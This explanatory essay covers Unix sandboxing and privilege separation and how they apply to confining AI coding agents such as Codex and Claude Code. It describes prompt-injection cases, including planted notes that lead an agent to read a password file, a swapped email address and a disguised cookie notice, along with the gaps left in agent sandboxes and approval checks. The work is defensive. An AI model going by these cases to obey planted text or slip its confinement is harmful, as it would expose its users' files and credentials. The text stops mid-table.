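Ordinary programs such as gzip do not support contracts, so a script can run them only in a sandbox. A SHILL kernel module labels each file with each sandbox's rights to it. A program's request must pass both the usual Unix permission check and a check against the label. When the program looks up a file in a directory it may search, the module gives the sandbox the appropriate rights to that file. It does not do this for "..", the parent directory, so permission to use one directory does not spread upward to the rest of the disk.

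Moore and colleagues tried SHILL on four jobs:

- *Grading homework.* They put an existing 61-line script, which compiles and tests students' programs, in a single sandbox. They then rewrote it in SHILL, in 78 lines plus 16 for the ambient script. The rewritten version also prevents one student's program from reading another student's work while the script grades it.
- *Installing the editor Emacs.* Only the function that downloads the source code can use the network, and only the installing function can write to the installation directory.
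- *Running the Apache web server.* The server can read its settings and web pages but not change them, and can write its logs but not read them.
- *Searching source code.* The script visits 57,817 files and runs the search program grep on the 15,376 whose names end in ".c".

The last job has the same check-then-use gap as the compression task. When Moore and colleagues ran an ordinary find command in one sandbox, a name that find had selected could refer to a different file by the time grep opened it. Their second version closes the gap by running each grep in its own sandbox, with a capability to the file that the search selected.

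This was also one of the slowest cases. Most jobs ran between no measurable amount and 21 per cent slower than without SHILL, but three took considerably longer. The table compares them with the grading script:

| Job | Time compared with no SHILL | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Grading, rewritten in SHILL | 1.13 times | Nearly all in the programs it ran |
| Downloading Emacs, sandboxed | 1.73 times | 0.63 of 1.66 seconds starting the language |
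| Searching, one sandbox per file | 6.01 times | 18 of 61 seconds setting up 15,292 sandboxes, and much of the rest checking contracts |
| Uninstalling Emacs, sandboxed | 6.61 times | 0.65 of 0.82 seconds starting the language |

The ratios make the delays look worse than they would feel. Setting up each sandbox in the search took a little over a millisecond, so giving each of Ana's 12 files its own sandbox would add almost nothing to the roughly half a second that SHILL takes to start.

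### Files that the command does not name

Even a simple program uses files that no user would think to name. Moore and colleagues found that cat needs eight capabilities for libraries and settings, besides those for its own program file, its input and its output.

Seaborn (2005), in *Plash 1.7 released*, divides a program's files into those the user passes as arguments and those the program is "linked with". By default, Plash applies least authority only to the first group and lets every program read all of /usr, /bin, /lib and /etc. This keeps commands short but exposes more files than most programs need. The audio encoder oggenc, for example, doesn't need /etc. A user can define a narrower set for a particular program, using a standard tool that lists the libraries the program loads.

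These definitions can also give a program access to files that its caller can't access. Seaborn saw that this brings back the confused deputy problem, since the program acts as a deputy for whoever calls it and ordinary Unix programs are easy to confuse. Moore and colleagues say that programs in a SHILL sandbox can also be confused, although the sandbox limits what a confused program can reach.

SHILL collects the hidden files in a *wallet*, which a script can fill automatically by searching the usual places. In the grading job, this search did not find everything. The OCaml compiler failed because it looked for libraries in a directory missing from the wallet, and another tool then failed because it could not write to /tmp. SHILL's debugging mode grants any access a program attempts and records it. The record shows what the program used in that run, including anything it used improperly,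 so somebody still has to read it.

The approach also works less well for programs that search widely. The command "find ." names one directory, but the grant has to cover everything below it. Coding agents constantly need grants this broad, since they may search a whole project for one function or run a test suite that opens hundreds of files. A contract like the one above can limit a search to file names and dates, but a search for text inside files has to read them all.

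### When the agent picks the names

All these systems infer what the user wants from what the user names. That inference fails if somebody else supplies the name. Ana's request in the compression task doesn't name any files. Her agent turns it into commands, and if the agent types them into Plash as Ana, Plash will treat each name as her choice. Suppose the stranger's notes lead the model to write "cat" followed by the path of her password file. Plash would grant cat only that file, and the agent would read the passwords from cat's output. Plash would then be in the same position as Tymshare's operating system.

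Such a shell would still protect Ana from the programs that her agent runs. If one of the 12 files exploits a bug in gzip, gzip can damage only the files named in that command. This is useful when an agent runs many programs on downloaded material, but it doesn't limit the agent itself.

To limit the agent as well, Ana would have to start it inside the restricted environment and supply its files from outside. She could pick them in a powerbox, which is reasonable for 12 files but impractical for a test suite. The agent could instead propose a list for her to approve, but Seaborn's powerbox deliberately prevents an application from suggesting a file, so that the user has to choose. A prefilled list with an approval button is similar to the dialog boxes he criticised. If the notes have influenced the model, the password file may be the ninth of 13 entries, and Ana may approve the list without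 reading that far.

A user can check a SHILL script by reading its contract, which is shorter than the script. Moore and colleagues assume that a script's author may be hostile and that the user will read the contract before running the script. For the grading script, that meant reading six lines instead of 78. A model could write the search and compression scripts under the same assumptions. But the contract for compression would specify only that the function may read and replace the files it receives. The ambient script determines which files those are, so it has to come from a person or a fixed rule.

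## Restricting Unix processes: Capsicum, pledge, unveil, seccomp and Landlock

Once a person or a fixed rule has chosen the 12 files, something has to keep the compression program from accessing any others. Plash did this with throwaway user IDs and chroot, which require root privileges to set up, and SHILL needed its own kernel module. FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Linux now have built-in system calls that let an ordinary process permanently give up part of its user's authority.

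### Capsicum

FreeBSD's Capsicum builds on the file descriptor, which already works much like a capability. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then calls cap_enter to enter *capability mode* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, *Capsicum*, 2010). From then on, the kernel refuses any request that identifies something by a name all processes share, such as a file path, a process ID or a network address. The program can use only the descriptors it holds, including any that other processes send it later.

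On ordinary Unix, a process with a read-only file descriptor can still use it to change the file's permission bits if the process's user owns the file. Capsicum therefore lets a program wrap a descriptor in a capability that lists which of roughly 60 rights the descriptor carries. A compression program could hold only the rights to read survey.csv and write survey.csv.gz. A program can derive new capabilities from old ones, but only with the same rights or fewer.

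A descriptor for a directory gives access to the files and directories beneath it. A process with a descriptor for /lib can open "libc.so.7" through it, but not "/etc/passwd" or "../etc/passwd". The 2010 design disallowed ".." anywhere in such a path because a subtler check would have been vulnerable to race conditions, though this made path lookups less flexible.

Every process that the program starts inherits capability mode, and none of them can leave it or gain authority by running a setuid program.

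A program in capability mode cannot open a file whose path it learns later, or connect to a new server, unless a process outside that mode does so for it. This causes problems for programs that delay part of their setup. Watson and colleagues added two lines to tcpdump, which displays network traffic, so that it entered capability mode just before it began to read packets. It could then no longer look up hostnames, because the standard library doesn't open its lookup settings until the first lookup. They changed tcpdump to send each lookup to a separate local program.

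The Capsicum version of gzip moves the compression code into a sandboxed process that receives two descriptors for each file. This change took 409 lines, about 16 per cent of gzip's source code, and added 2.4 milliseconds to each run. Both versions took nearly the same time on files of half a megabyte or more, so Ana would not notice the difference on files over 10 megabytes. In early tests the sandboxed gzip was faster than the original, but only because the new code did not pass on the chosen compression level.

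Google's Chromium browser gave Watson and colleagues a way to compare Capsicum with other sandboxes. Chromium displays web pages in separate *renderer* processes, which a hostile page might take over, and developers had confined these in different ways on different systems:

| System | Mechanism | Lines of code | What a renderer could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access control lists | 22,350 | Internet servers, and USB sticks whose format has no access lists |
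| Linux | chroot | 605 | The network and the X server |
| Linux | SELinux, with rules an administrator writes | 200 | Every file in /etc, and the terminal |
| Linux | seccomp, in its 2010 form | 11,301 | Any file, for reading |
| macOS | Seatbelt, with a separate policy file | 560 | Font directories and other permitted paths |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 | The descriptors it held |

Most of the Windows code forwards refused calls to a trusted process, which decides whether to carry them out. The figure for Capsicum is low partly because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into processes that pass descriptors to one another. Capsicum's designers made the comparison themselves, and several of the other systems have changed since 2010.

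### Pledge and unveil

On OpenBSD, a program calls `pledge` to declare what kinds of operation it will still need. The manual page, *pledge(2)*, lists about three dozen groups of system functions, and the program names the ones it will keep as *promises*. For example, "stdio" covers memory, timers and descriptors that are already open, "rpath" covers reading files, "cpath" covers creating and deleting them, and "inet" covers the internet. If the program then tries something outside its promises, the kernel usually kills it. A program that includes the promise "error" gets an error instead.

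Promises do not distinguish one file from another, so OpenBSD has a second call, unveil, that restricts access by path. The first call to unveil hides the entire file system except for one path, and further calls can reveal more. Letters set the permissions for each path, allowing the process to read (r), write (w), execute (x), or create and remove (c). A rule for a file overrides a rule for the directory above it. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, a hidden file looks as if it doesn't exist.

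Here is a policy for the compression task, for a small program that contains its own compression code:

    unveil("/home/ana/reports/survey.csv", "rc");
    unveil("/home/ana/reports/survey.csv.gz", "rwc");
    (two similar lines for each of the other 11 files)
    pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr", NULL);

The "fattr" promise lets the program copy the original file's date and permission bits. The last line also locks the set of paths, because the list omits the "unveil" promise.

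This fits the task much better than a second Unix account. The program can replace the 12 files but cannot open, change or delete the other 388 in the same directories. A rule can name survey.csv.gz before it exists, because unveil records files by name.

The other two steps fit less well. As in Plash, read access includes file contents, so a search program would need permission to read all 50,000 files. A program that mails the list over the network would need "inet", which allows connections to any address.

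A process can give up more promises later but never recover one, and once it has locked its paths it cannot add any. A child process created with fork has the same limits. A new program started with exec has no pledge restrictions unless the old one specified some in pledge's second argument (NULL above). Unveil doesn't hide any paths from the new program either, according to its manual page.

### Seccomp filters

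The early version of Linux's seccomp that Watson and colleagues examined allowed a process only to read and write its open descriptors and to exit. Chromium's developers had to add a trusted thread to make other system calls for the renderer, with more than a thousand lines of hand-written assembly code.

Since 2012 a process has been able to install a *filter* instead. This is a short program that the kernel runs at every system call the process makes. The filter receives the number of the call and the values in the registers that carry its arguments, and it can allow the call, make it fail, or kill the process. The registers hold numbers, so what the filter can learn depends on how each call passes its arguments:

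| Call | What a filter can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| socket | That the process wants an internet connection | Which server it will contact |
| connect | Which descriptor the process is using | The address of the server |
| openat | Whether the process wants to write | The name of the file |
| openat2 | The descriptor of the starting directory | The name, and whether it wants to write |

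File names and network addresses are too long for a register, so the program stores them in memory and passes a *pointer*, the location where they begin. A filter cannot read the memory a pointer points to. Even if it could, the check would be unsafe, because another thread could change the name after the filter had read it and before the kernel did. The same gap between check and use made access() unreliable in setuid programs.

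A filter can therefore block whole kinds of action, such as using the internet or changing permission bits, but it can't let gzip open survey.csv while blocking it from opening the password file.

Child processes inherit seccomp filters, and the filters remain in place when a process starts a different program. A process can add filters but can't remove them. If the filters give different results for a system call, the kernel applies the strictest one.

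### Landlock

Landlock, another Linux mechanism, does distinguish between files. The kernel documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), gives its purpose as the "restriction of ambient rights". A process first lists the kinds of action the kernel should refuse by default, such as reading files, deleting files or making TCP connections. It then adds rules that allow some of these actions for particular files, directories or network ports, and applies the whole set to itself. Actions not on the list are unaffected, so a new kernel with more kinds of restriction doesn't break old programs.

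If a process runs gzip in the usual way, a rule set for the compression step might look like this, in shortened form:

    controlled: all file actions, all TCP and UDP actions
    /usr                     execute, read files, list directories
    each of the 12 files     read
    their 3 directories      create, write, truncate and delete files

The first rule lets gzip and its libraries load. No rule allows access to a port, so gzip cannot use TCP or UDP. The last rule grants more access than gzip needs. It has to cover whole directories because a rule can only refer to something that exists, and survey.csv.gz does not exist yet. Landlock also ties permission to delete a file to the directory that holds it. Gzip could therefore overwrite or delete any of the 400 files in those directories, whereas the OpenBSD policy covered only the 12 files and their compressed copies.

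A trusted launcher can shorten the rule set, because Landlock does not restrict reading and writing files that are already open when its rules take effect. The launcher opens survey.csv for reading and a new survey.csv.gz for writing, and starts gzip with these as its input and output. The rule set then needs only the line for /usr. When gzip finishes, the launcher checks the copy and deletes the original.

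Landlock happens to suit the search well because it cannot refuse requests for a file's size and date. A rule set that lets the search program list the directories in /home/ana but not read the files in them therefore gives the program what it needs.

Landlock also cannot block changes to a file's permission bits, owner or dates. The ordinary Unix checks still apply, but they let a program running as Ana change the permissions on her own files. A program that Landlock bars from reading her private notes could therefore still make them readable to other accounts. A seccomp filter can block the system calls that make these changes. Landlock's network rules specify a port but not a server, so a rule for port 587, which mail programs commonly use to send messages, would cover every mail server that listens on that port.

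Landlock also makes exceptions difficult. A right granted on a directory applies to everything below it, and a later rule in the same rule set cannot remove that right for one subdirectory. A process can apply further rule sets, up to a limit of 16, and all of them must then allow an action. But to protect one subdirectory, the new set would have to list everything else that should stay accessible.

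The process cannot lift its restrictions, and all its later children inherit them. A process without root's powers must also set a flag called *no_new_privs*, which stops it from gaining authority through setuid programs. Seccomp filters have the same requirement. Salaün explains that the flag is needed because a setuid program that ran with extra authority under unexpected restrictions could become a confused deputy.

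Landlock started in Linux 5.13 with rules for files, and its developers have since extended it in numbered versions, several of them in 2026. Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* made it possible to restrict every thread of a running program at once. The update for Linux 7.1 added control over connections to named local sockets, such as the one ssh-agent uses to offer its keys, and the update for 7.2 added control over UDP. The update for 7.3, which the documentation lists as version 11, lets a process set no_new_privs and apply its rules in a single call. Linux 7.3 was released on 18 October, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The documentation from that month also describes a version 12, which can limit the use of capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides root privilege, but the changes for 7.3 do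 not include it.

Because users have different kernels, Salaün advises programs to check which version of Landlock is present and drop any restriction that version doesn't support. On a kernel without Landlock, the sample code prints a message and continues without restrictions. This is sensible for a program that sandboxes itself to guard against its own bugs, but a launcher for an agent should probably refuse to start, since its user may be relying on the sandbox.

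### The five mechanisms compared

| | What the process declares | What the kernel refuses | After exec | Can the process undo it? | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Rights on each descriptor | Anything named by path, process ID or address | Continues | No | Access by ordinary file names |
| pledge | Groups of operations | Operations in other groups, usually by killing the process | Continues only if the process arranged it | No | Which file or server |
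| unveil | Paths and what it may do there | All other paths | Ends | Not once locked | Network limits |
| seccomp filter | Tests on call numbers and register values | Calls that fail the tests | Continues | No | File names and server addresses |
| Landlock | Controlled actions, with rules for files and ports | Controlled actions that no rule allows | Continues | No | Which server, exceptions within a directory, changes to permission bits |

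### Programs that restrict themselves, and launchers

The "After exec" column matters most for agents. Under Capsicum, tcpdump restricts itself by opening its network device with its full initial authority, then giving that authority up before it handles untrusted packets. Its developers know what it needs at each moment, so the limits can be very tight. But these limits protect the user only from what goes wrong after they take effect, and the user has to trust the program to apply them at all.

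An agent's shell runs compilers, search tools and test programs, many of which never restrict themselves, as well as scripts that the model wrote a moment earlier. Something else has to restrict them. On Linux it can work like this:

1. The agent's local program forks.
2. The child sets no_new_privs and applies a Landlock rule set to itself, perhaps with a seccomp filter.
3. The child execs the shell, which runs under those limits, as does everything the shell starts.

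The local program keeps the user's full authority, which it may need to contact the model or run a command the user has specially approved.

OpenBSD's calls are less suited to this. A launcher can impose promises on the next program, but according to the manual it cannot hide paths from that program. The manual calls removing arbitrary parts of the file system for arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept", because the programs may misbehave badly when their files disappear. Capsicum's capability mode does survive exec, but an ordinary program then fails at startup because it opens its libraries by path. Capsicum comes with a special loader that finds libraries through descriptors, but a program that then opens its own files by name will still not work.

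Watson and colleagues considered a shell that would run each command in a Capsicum sandbox, much as Plash had sandboxed commands by other means. They thought this was promising for programs that read one stream and write another. But when gzip works on named files, it also has to create new files and choose their names, and they doubted that the logic for doing so belonged in a shell.

A launcher also has to grant, at the start, all the access a command will need. If gzip restricted itself, it could give up access to its libraries after loading them, but a launcher has to leave that access in place. The launcher's rules have to be broad for a command nobody has seen before, such as a project's test suite.

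### How coding agents confine their commands

Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, come with launchers of this kind. On macOS, both use Apple's Seatbelt, which descends from the system that Chromium used in 2010.

Codex has changed how it restricts commands on Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that Codex used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block network access. By March 2026, according to *Codex CLI Network Security* (2026), administrators could use the "use_legacy_landlock" setting to force Codex to use a program called bubblewrap instead. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap.

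Bubblewrap relies on *namespaces*, which give a process and its descendants their own view of part of the system. The launcher can leave directories out of that view, make them read-only, or provide no network connection. Salaün objects that namespaces were not designed for access control, lack fine-grained restrictions, and are complex enough to cause security problems of their own. But they handle exceptions better than Landlock. According to a guide to Codex hosted by Mintlify, the subdirectories .git, which holds a project's history, and .codex, which holds Codex's own settings, stay read-only even inside a directory that the agent may write to. A namespace can easily make one subdirectory read-only, which may be one reason OpenAI made the change.

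*Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026) explains that Codex's usual mode, "workspace-write", lets commands write to the directory where the agent started and any others the user adds. Reading is much less restricted. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) quotes source code in which this mode allows commands to read everything. According to OpenAI, users can block access to particular files, such as those that hold secrets, by marking their paths "none". By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write to the working directory and a temporary directory for the session. Arrange Act Assert, a software developer's site, points out that the sandbox cannot identify the user's secret files by itself.

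Commands in Codex's workspace-write mode have no network access unless the user turns it on. According to OpenAI, the user can then also turn on a *proxy*, a program that all the commands' traffic must pass through, with a list of domains to allow or deny. Unlike Landlock and seccomp, the proxy can check which site a command is trying to connect to. Claude Code also filters its commands' traffic through a proxy. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter arrangement for the company's own staff, in which a central policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval of unfamiliar domains. The policy also forbids staff to run Codex without a sandbox. However, it makes each developer's entire ~/development folder writable, which is convenient but gives an agent working on one project access to all the others.

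When a command needs more access than the sandbox allows, Codex can ask for approval from the user or, if the user prefers, from a second AI agent. Under the "never" setting, Codex does not ask, so commands that the sandbox blocks stay blocked. If the user combines this setting with "danger-full-access" mode, every command runs with the user's full authority. Users can also write rules that allow commands with a certain beginning, such as "git push", to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends these rules over widening the sandbox for every command, which is reasonable as long as the rules are few and specific.

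### What remains exposed

In workspace-write mode, the directory where Ana starts Codex determines which files it can change without asking, whatever the task. If she gives it the compression task in /home/ana/reports, it can search her whole home directory and compress the large files in that folder, but it has to ask before compressing large files elsewhere or mailing the list. If she starts it in /home/ana instead, it can change nearly all of her 50,000 files, so a model that misread the size limit could compress thousands of them without asking.

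Broad read access lets any command the agent runs read the user's saved passwords, unless she has blocked access to the file that holds them. With the network turned off, the command can't send the passwords anywhere itself. But its output, including any passwords it prints, becomes part of the context, which the agent sends to the company that runs the model.

Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but not the agent's other built-in tools, *hooks* (commands that the user has set to run at certain points), or MCP servers (separate programs that offer the model extra tools). Anthropic provides a separate package that puts the whole agent, including all of these, inside one Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox. Even that sandbox cannot limit what a remote service does after it receives a valid request. For such services, OpenAI's *Agent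 approvals & security* says that Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool labelled as destructive. This safeguard works only if the developer labelled the tool honestly and correctly.

Network filters have a similar limit, because they control where data goes but not what it contains. Claude Code's proxy, for example, does not inspect encrypted traffic. If Ana allows her mail provider's domain so that the agent can send the list, messages to her colleague and to a thief go to the same server, and the proxy cannot distinguish them.

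## Privilege separation: dividing the part that decides from the part that acts

A sandbox applies one set of limits to everything inside it. If one step of a job needs the user's mail password, the whole sandboxed program must be able to read it. *Privilege separation* avoids this by splitting a program into a large part with little authority and a small part with more, joined by a narrow interface. The large part handles anything that comes from strangers. When it needs an action it isn't allowed to perform, it sends a request to the small part, which checks the request before carrying it out.

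### How OpenSSH divides a login

OpenSSH is the program through which many people log in to remote machines. Its server needs root's authority throughout a session, for instance to create terminals and to sign messages with the machine's private key. In early versions, the process that held this authority also interpreted whatever arrived from the network, so a bug in that code could make a stranger root. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two:

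1. For each new connection, the server starts a *monitor*, which keeps root's authority. The monitor forks a child.
2. The child confines itself to an empty directory and switches to an otherwise unused user ID. Only then does it start reading from the network.
3. The child sends its requests to the monitor through a socket. The monitor accepts only the types of request that are valid at the current stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other.
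4. After a successful login, the child hands its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child that runs under the user's own ID.

| Stage | What the child may request |
|---|---|
| Start of the connection | Parameters for agreeing on encryption keys, and a signature that proves the machine's identity, once each |
| Keys agreed | Whether a user name is valid |
| Name checked | Whether a password or another proof of identity is correct |
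| Logged in | A new terminal, and what it needs to renew the encryption keys |

The monitor never gives the child the private key, only signatures made with it. When the child needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the child a file descriptor.

After the split, 8,391 of about 26,000 lines of code, including libraries, still ran with special privileges. That was 32 per cent of the total, and the share in OpenSSH's own code was 25 per cent. Provos and colleagues therefore estimate that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privileges. The estimate assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. The split required changes to about 950 existing lines and about 3,000 new ones. It had almost no effect on speed. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and an uncompressed transfer of 10 megabytes took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989.

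Privilege separation would have limited the damage from five known flaws in OpenSSH. Three could let a stranger become root without logging in. They were in the code that processed network packets, the code for one login method, and the compression library zlib. Inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have uncovered the zlib bug. With privilege separation, the attacker would have controlled only a process with an unused user ID in an empty directory. The other two flaws let a logged-in user become root. With the split, that user would have gained nothing, because the second child has only the user's own authority. Some of these flaws were discovered only after Provos and colleagues had built the new design, so they had not simply fitted it to known bugs. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

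### Why few programs are built this way

Mail servers are easier to divide than login servers, because their parts can work at different times and need less contact with one another. Daniel Bernstein's qmail, from the 1990s, consists of several small programs, each of which treats the others' output as untrusted. It uses separate user IDs for the programs that receive messages from the network, manage the queue and send messages to other machines. Someone who takes over the receiving program can submit bad messages but cannot open users' mailboxes. Postfix, another mail server, also divides its work among cooperating processes.

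In *Make Least Privilege a Right (Not a Privilege)*, Krohn, Efstathopoulos and colleagues explain why such programs remained rare. Their web server runs each function of a site, such as showing an inbox or changing a password, in a separate process. Before starting these processes, a launcher must build a closed directory with copies of the libraries and settings they need, find unused user and group IDs, and change the ownership of each program file. It must also kill any leftover processes that use those IDs. Several of these steps need root, so the launcher must have full authority even though the design is meant to reduce authority. Unix also has no reliable way to reserve a user ID, so two launchers could choose the same one.

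Each project works out these mechanics for itself, and auditing the result may require reading tens of thousands of lines of code. Krohn and colleagues blame the practice of starting with a privileged process and removing authority piece by piece. They would rather start with a process that has no authority and add what it needs, as capability systems do. Capsicum and Landlock have since made part of this easier by letting a process restrict itself without root privileges. But programmers still have to decide where to divide a program and which requests to allow between the parts.

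### An executor that checks what it receives

OpenSSH's split protects the machine partly because the child can send the monitor only a few kinds of request, most of them queries. The monitor can also verify most requests without trusting the child. The monitor itself checks passwords against the password database, and it keeps its own record of the login, so a hijacked child cannot skip a stage by pretending that the user has already logged in. The monitor cannot always detect a malicious request. For example, a hijacked child could ask it to sign the wrong data, but would get only one such signature before login.

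Rodney, a softbot from the 1990s, had a separate planner and executor, but the executor ran whatever commands it received, so the separation gave no protection. Some language-model agents also write a plan before they act, with no independent check on their actions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compares such agents with ones that decide each step as they go, using 500 attacks on each model in each mode. Planning first lowered the attack success rate for three of the four models. The largest drop was 20 per cent, for Gemini 3 Flash, but more than 90 per cent of attacks on that model had succeeded without planning, so most still succeeded with it.

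For the compression task, suppose Ana's agent runs under an account that cannot open her files, and a small executor runs under her own. Ana gives the executor the size, the age and her colleague's address directly. It could then accept just three requests, similar to the aliases in the padded-cell example but each valid only at a certain stage:

| Request | When it is valid | What the executor does |
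|---|---|---|
| Search | Once, at the start | Applies Ana's limits, numbers the 12 matches and keeps the list |
| Compress file *n* | After the search, once for each number from 1 to 12 | Confirms that the file has not changed, makes and tests the compressed copy, then deletes the original |
| Send the list | Once, after the last compression | Writes the message from its own list and sends it to the address Ana gave |

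None of these requests contains a file name, an address or free text, so the model cannot use them to mail out Ana's passwords. The model could still leave a file uncompressed, which would also stop the list from being sent.

This executor is safe because it leaves the model almost nothing to decide. But a short script could do the same job, and Ana's next chore would need a new executor. A more general approach is to keep a set of functions and connect the agent only to those the current task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this on the seL4 kernel with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data their tools return. A model that followed these instructions made 2,095 calls to functions outside its task, and the kernel blocked them all. But the kernel controls only which functions the agent calls, so something else has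 to check the address of any message.

### Two models and a controller

Ana's colleague would also like a line on what each file contains, so something has to read the files, and text derived from them has to reach the message. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) was an early proposal for handling this. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from strangers. A *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. The *controller*, ordinary software that sits between the two models, stores the text under variable names.

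To describe a file, the privileged model instructs the controller to read it, store the contents as $VAR1, and get a one-line summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the contents to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to put $VAR2 in the message. Because the privileged model receives only the two variable names, a hostile paragraph in the file cannot give it new instructions. The quarantined model may follow the paragraph, but it can do no more than return a bad summary.

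Willison lets an answer reach the privileged model only if it is a choice from a fixed set of categories that the controller can verify. He still calls the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets hostile text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the text to persuade the user to do something harmful, for example to paste private data into a website.

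The pattern has another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model, which never sees the address, will send the document there. The attacker has changed a value used in one step of the task, but the steps themselves are the same.

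### CaMeL's program and labels

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. For Ana's task, the program might look like this:

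    files = find_files(larger_than_mb=10, unchanged_days=7)
    report = []
    for f in files:
        text = read_file(f)
        line = ask_quarantined("Describe this in one line", text)
        report.append(line)
        compress(f)
    send_email(to="colleague@example.org", body=report)

The model writes all of this before anything opens a file, so a paragraph that a stranger wrote in one of the 12 files cannot add a step that reads the passwords, however persuasive it is.

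The interpreter labels each value, much as in Rajani and colleagues' scheme, but the labels record who may read the value as well as where it came from. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for combining labels. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, and z depends on both x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y),

and z counts as trusted only if x and y both do. Suppose the colleague may read survey.csv but not another of the large files, salaries.csv:

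| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The address | Ana's request | Ana and the colleague |
| The line on survey.csv | That file, through the quarantined model | Ana and the colleague |
| The line on salaries.csv | That file, through the quarantined model | Ana |
| The report | All the files | Ana |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for send_email could require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the body. Here the address passes, but the body fails because of the line on salaries.csv, so the interpreter prompts Ana for approval before sending anything. This check would catch the leak even if no attacker were involved. With Bob's document, the address is untrusted because it comes from the notes, so the interpreter would again stop and prompt the user, unless the user had already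 approved it.

The labels don't make the descriptions true, because a hostile file can still make the quarantined model describe it as something else. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any scheme that requires this of users. Policies that are too strict bring back the habit Seaborn warned about, of approving every request.

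### What the division costs

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9 per cent of tasks, and 41.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9 per cent of tasks. To save computing time, they had limited the privileged model to 3 attempts at each program instead of 10. This limit explains little of the loss, because they put CaMeL's original completion rate at about 35 per cent.

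A more important reason is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the agent finds. If Ana asks her agent to carry out the items on a list that someone emailed to her, the privileged model cannot plan the steps because it is not allowed to read the list. Labels can also block harmless work. *SPA* (2026) tested another system that plans first, with and without label checks. The checks stopped about 53 per cent of runs before they started, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a more sensitive tool. Task completion fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Planning first had already limited attacks to 4 successes in 949 runs, and the checks prevented those 4. That is a large drop in task completion to prevent four attacks, though the benchmark's attackers had not designed their text to defeat this system.

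Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these make the defences look worse than they are. In real use, an undefended agent usually has to ask a person before any consequential action, whereas a system with labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action is safe. Their agent, Prudentia, also shows the planning model the labels and policies so it can avoid unnecessary conflicts. For the emailed list, Prudentia can ask Ana once to *endorse* the email, which makes its contents trusted, instead of asking about each of ten actions. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES, the system it builds on, and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks when nobody was available to decide. But endorsement removes the protection for that email, so Ana would need to read all of it first.

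### When the executor offers a shell

These designs work best when each tool has a fixed meaning. A policy can refer to the recipient of `send_email` because that argument always holds an address. The text of a shell command, by contrast, may not show what the command will do. For example, `make test` runs whatever the project's files specify. An executor that offers a general shell therefore has no narrow interface and cannot check a request without trusting whoever sent it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), which applies divisions like these to ten kinds of agent, considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

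Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same problem, since a click can log in, delete data or open a hostile site depending on where it lands. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a plan with many branches. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to a plan, but they could influence which branch the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent would click under its plan. The paper left out policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

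One defense is to leave the shell as it is and restrict what reaches the model that controls it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) applies this to a bug-fixing agent. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, which may come from a stranger. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists to the agent that controls the shell, such as the type of bug, a file number and the lines to look at. These values cannot contain an instruction, but they can be wrong and send the second agent to the wrong place.

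Hu and colleagues relax this rule in Twin Agent. One agent reads the report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to another, which runs the commands. The design assumes that a successful attack on a strong model needs more text than that, and a second model screens the hints. Both groups used GPT-5.2 on bugs from real projects, but on different selections with different attacks:

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
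|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, no defence | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues, numbers and fixed choices only | 45.0% | 0% |
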